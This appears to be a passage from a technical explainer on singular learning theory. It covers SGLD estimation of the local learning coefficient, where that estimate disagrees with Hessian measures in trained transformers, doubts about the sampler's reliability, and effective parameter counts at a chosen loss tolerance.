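Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of examples and slightly back towards θ*, then adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

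They also prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two fixed positive numbers, which affects c but not the exponent. The learning coefficient therefore avoids both faults of the Hessian, but it is a single number, so it doesn't identify the directions it counts.

The pull makes the estimate less clean than the theory. A quadratic direction with curvature h should add ½ to λ, but with the pull it adds

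½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

This is close to ½ when h is much larger than γ/nβ and close to zero when h is much smaller. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and a million examples for their larger test networks, which puts the dividing line at about 0.000014. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, which puts it at about 0.00033. The sampler therefore has its own soft eigenvalue cut-off. Rescaling the weights changes h but not γ, so the estimate isn't perfectly independent of scale.

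### Where it disagrees with Hessian measures

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. Theorists have derived the learning coefficient for these networks, and the estimates agreed well with the derived values in networks with up to 100 million weights. When the team trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

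Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the degeneracy estimate directly with the Hessian in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They tracked the estimate while training two transformers, a language model with about three million weights and a smaller model, with about 50,000, that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. In the smaller model, Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

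Hoogland and colleagues used the learning coefficient to draw the boundaries between stages, so the Hessian's failure to reproduce them would mean little by itself. But most of the stages also matched separately measured changes in the models' behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the Hessian missed real changes. The language model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then developed attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. The smaller transformer first learned an answer that didn't depend on its examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the rules it was trained on.

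This doesn't show that the networks have many quartic directions. The trace and the largest eigenvalues depend mainly on the steepest directions, so they could stay nearly the same while thousands of shallow directions changed, even if the loss were exactly quadratic. Comparing the estimate with a count of eigenvalues above γ/nβ would be a fairer test of whether higher-order flatness matters.

### Doubts about the estimator

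No one has proved that the sampler works on networks like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual guarantees assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks exceed those limits. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, and earlier work had shown that the basic form of this sampler diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that using a pull toward θ* instead of a strict boundary around it gives the right coefficient.

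Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers at points where they could calculate the coefficient exactly. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest value at any optimal setting of the weights, which may be below the value at the point they sampled. Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, where the Hessian most needs correcting. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the coefficients more reliably, but their estimates were too high at typical points.

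For real networks, there is rarely a known answer to tune against. In a four-layer transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes another failure, in which a badly chosen step size let the sampler move into a different state with lower loss. The estimate is negative if the samples have a lower average loss than the trained weights.

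The estimate also depends on γ, the strength of the pull. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sampled around one fixed model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. The soft cut-off would produce roughly this relationship if the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, because more of them fall below the cut-off as γ rises. Estimates made with the same settings can therefore be compared, but a single estimate means little without its γ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives exact values to check estimates against, but only for models with two parameters.

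Another objection concerns what the number means. A low coefficient shows that a function is easy for this particular network to express, which needn't make the function simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this, partly in reply to a critic, with a model that has one weight:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Suppose a model with one weight w computes a random lookup table f₂ at w = 0 and a simple function f₁, such as copying the input, at w = 1. Near w = 0, the model's output differs from f₂ by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the loss grows as w¹⁶ and the local learning coefficient is 1/16. At w = 1, the coefficient is ½. The lookup table has the lower coefficient only because of how the model's output depends on w. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave better, but they leave the question open.

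### Flat enough for a chosen tolerance

The learning coefficient describes the limit of zero tolerance, where only exact degeneracy counts. Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count uses the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε. In their example from earlier, a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with small c, the two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. (The paper puts the crossover near c^¼, which appears to be a misprint for c⁴.) With c = 0.1, the Hessian is 0.02 at every tolerance, but the effective parameter count changes with the tolerance.

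| Tolerance ε | Reach of the low-loss region | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

At the smallest tolerance, the direction behaves as the Hessian predicts. At the largest, the quadratic term hardly matters, and counting by eigenvalues would give nearly twice the effective number.

For an ordinary quadratic direction, a tolerance turns into an eigenvalue cut-off only when we also say how far the weights may move. A step of length r costs ½hr², so it stays within the tolerance if

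h < 2ε / r²

With ε = 0.01, a direction counts as flat if its eigenvalue is below 2 for steps of 0.1, below 0.02 for steps of 1, and below 0.0002 for steps of 10. If eigenvalues decline as gradually as Meterez and colleagues measured, lowering the eigenvalue cut-off tenfold would put about eleven times as many directions above it.

Bushnaq and colleagues derive a similar rule for activations. If the typical activation along a principal component is s, changing a weight applied to it by about 1 changes the layer's output by about s and the loss by about s². Components with s below √ε therefore count as free. The rule assumes that later layers don't greatly amplify the change.

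Whether a component counts as free also depends on scale. With ε = 0.01 the cut-off is s = 0.1, so a component with s = 0.05 counts as free. If we multiply the activations by 10 and divide the weights applied to them by 10, the network computes the same function, but s rises to 0.5 and the component no longer counts as free, because a weight change of 1 is now ten times larger relative to the weights. To decide whether a component can be removed, we can avoid this problem by comparing ½hC² with ε, because C is the distance the weights move and it shrinks as h grows.
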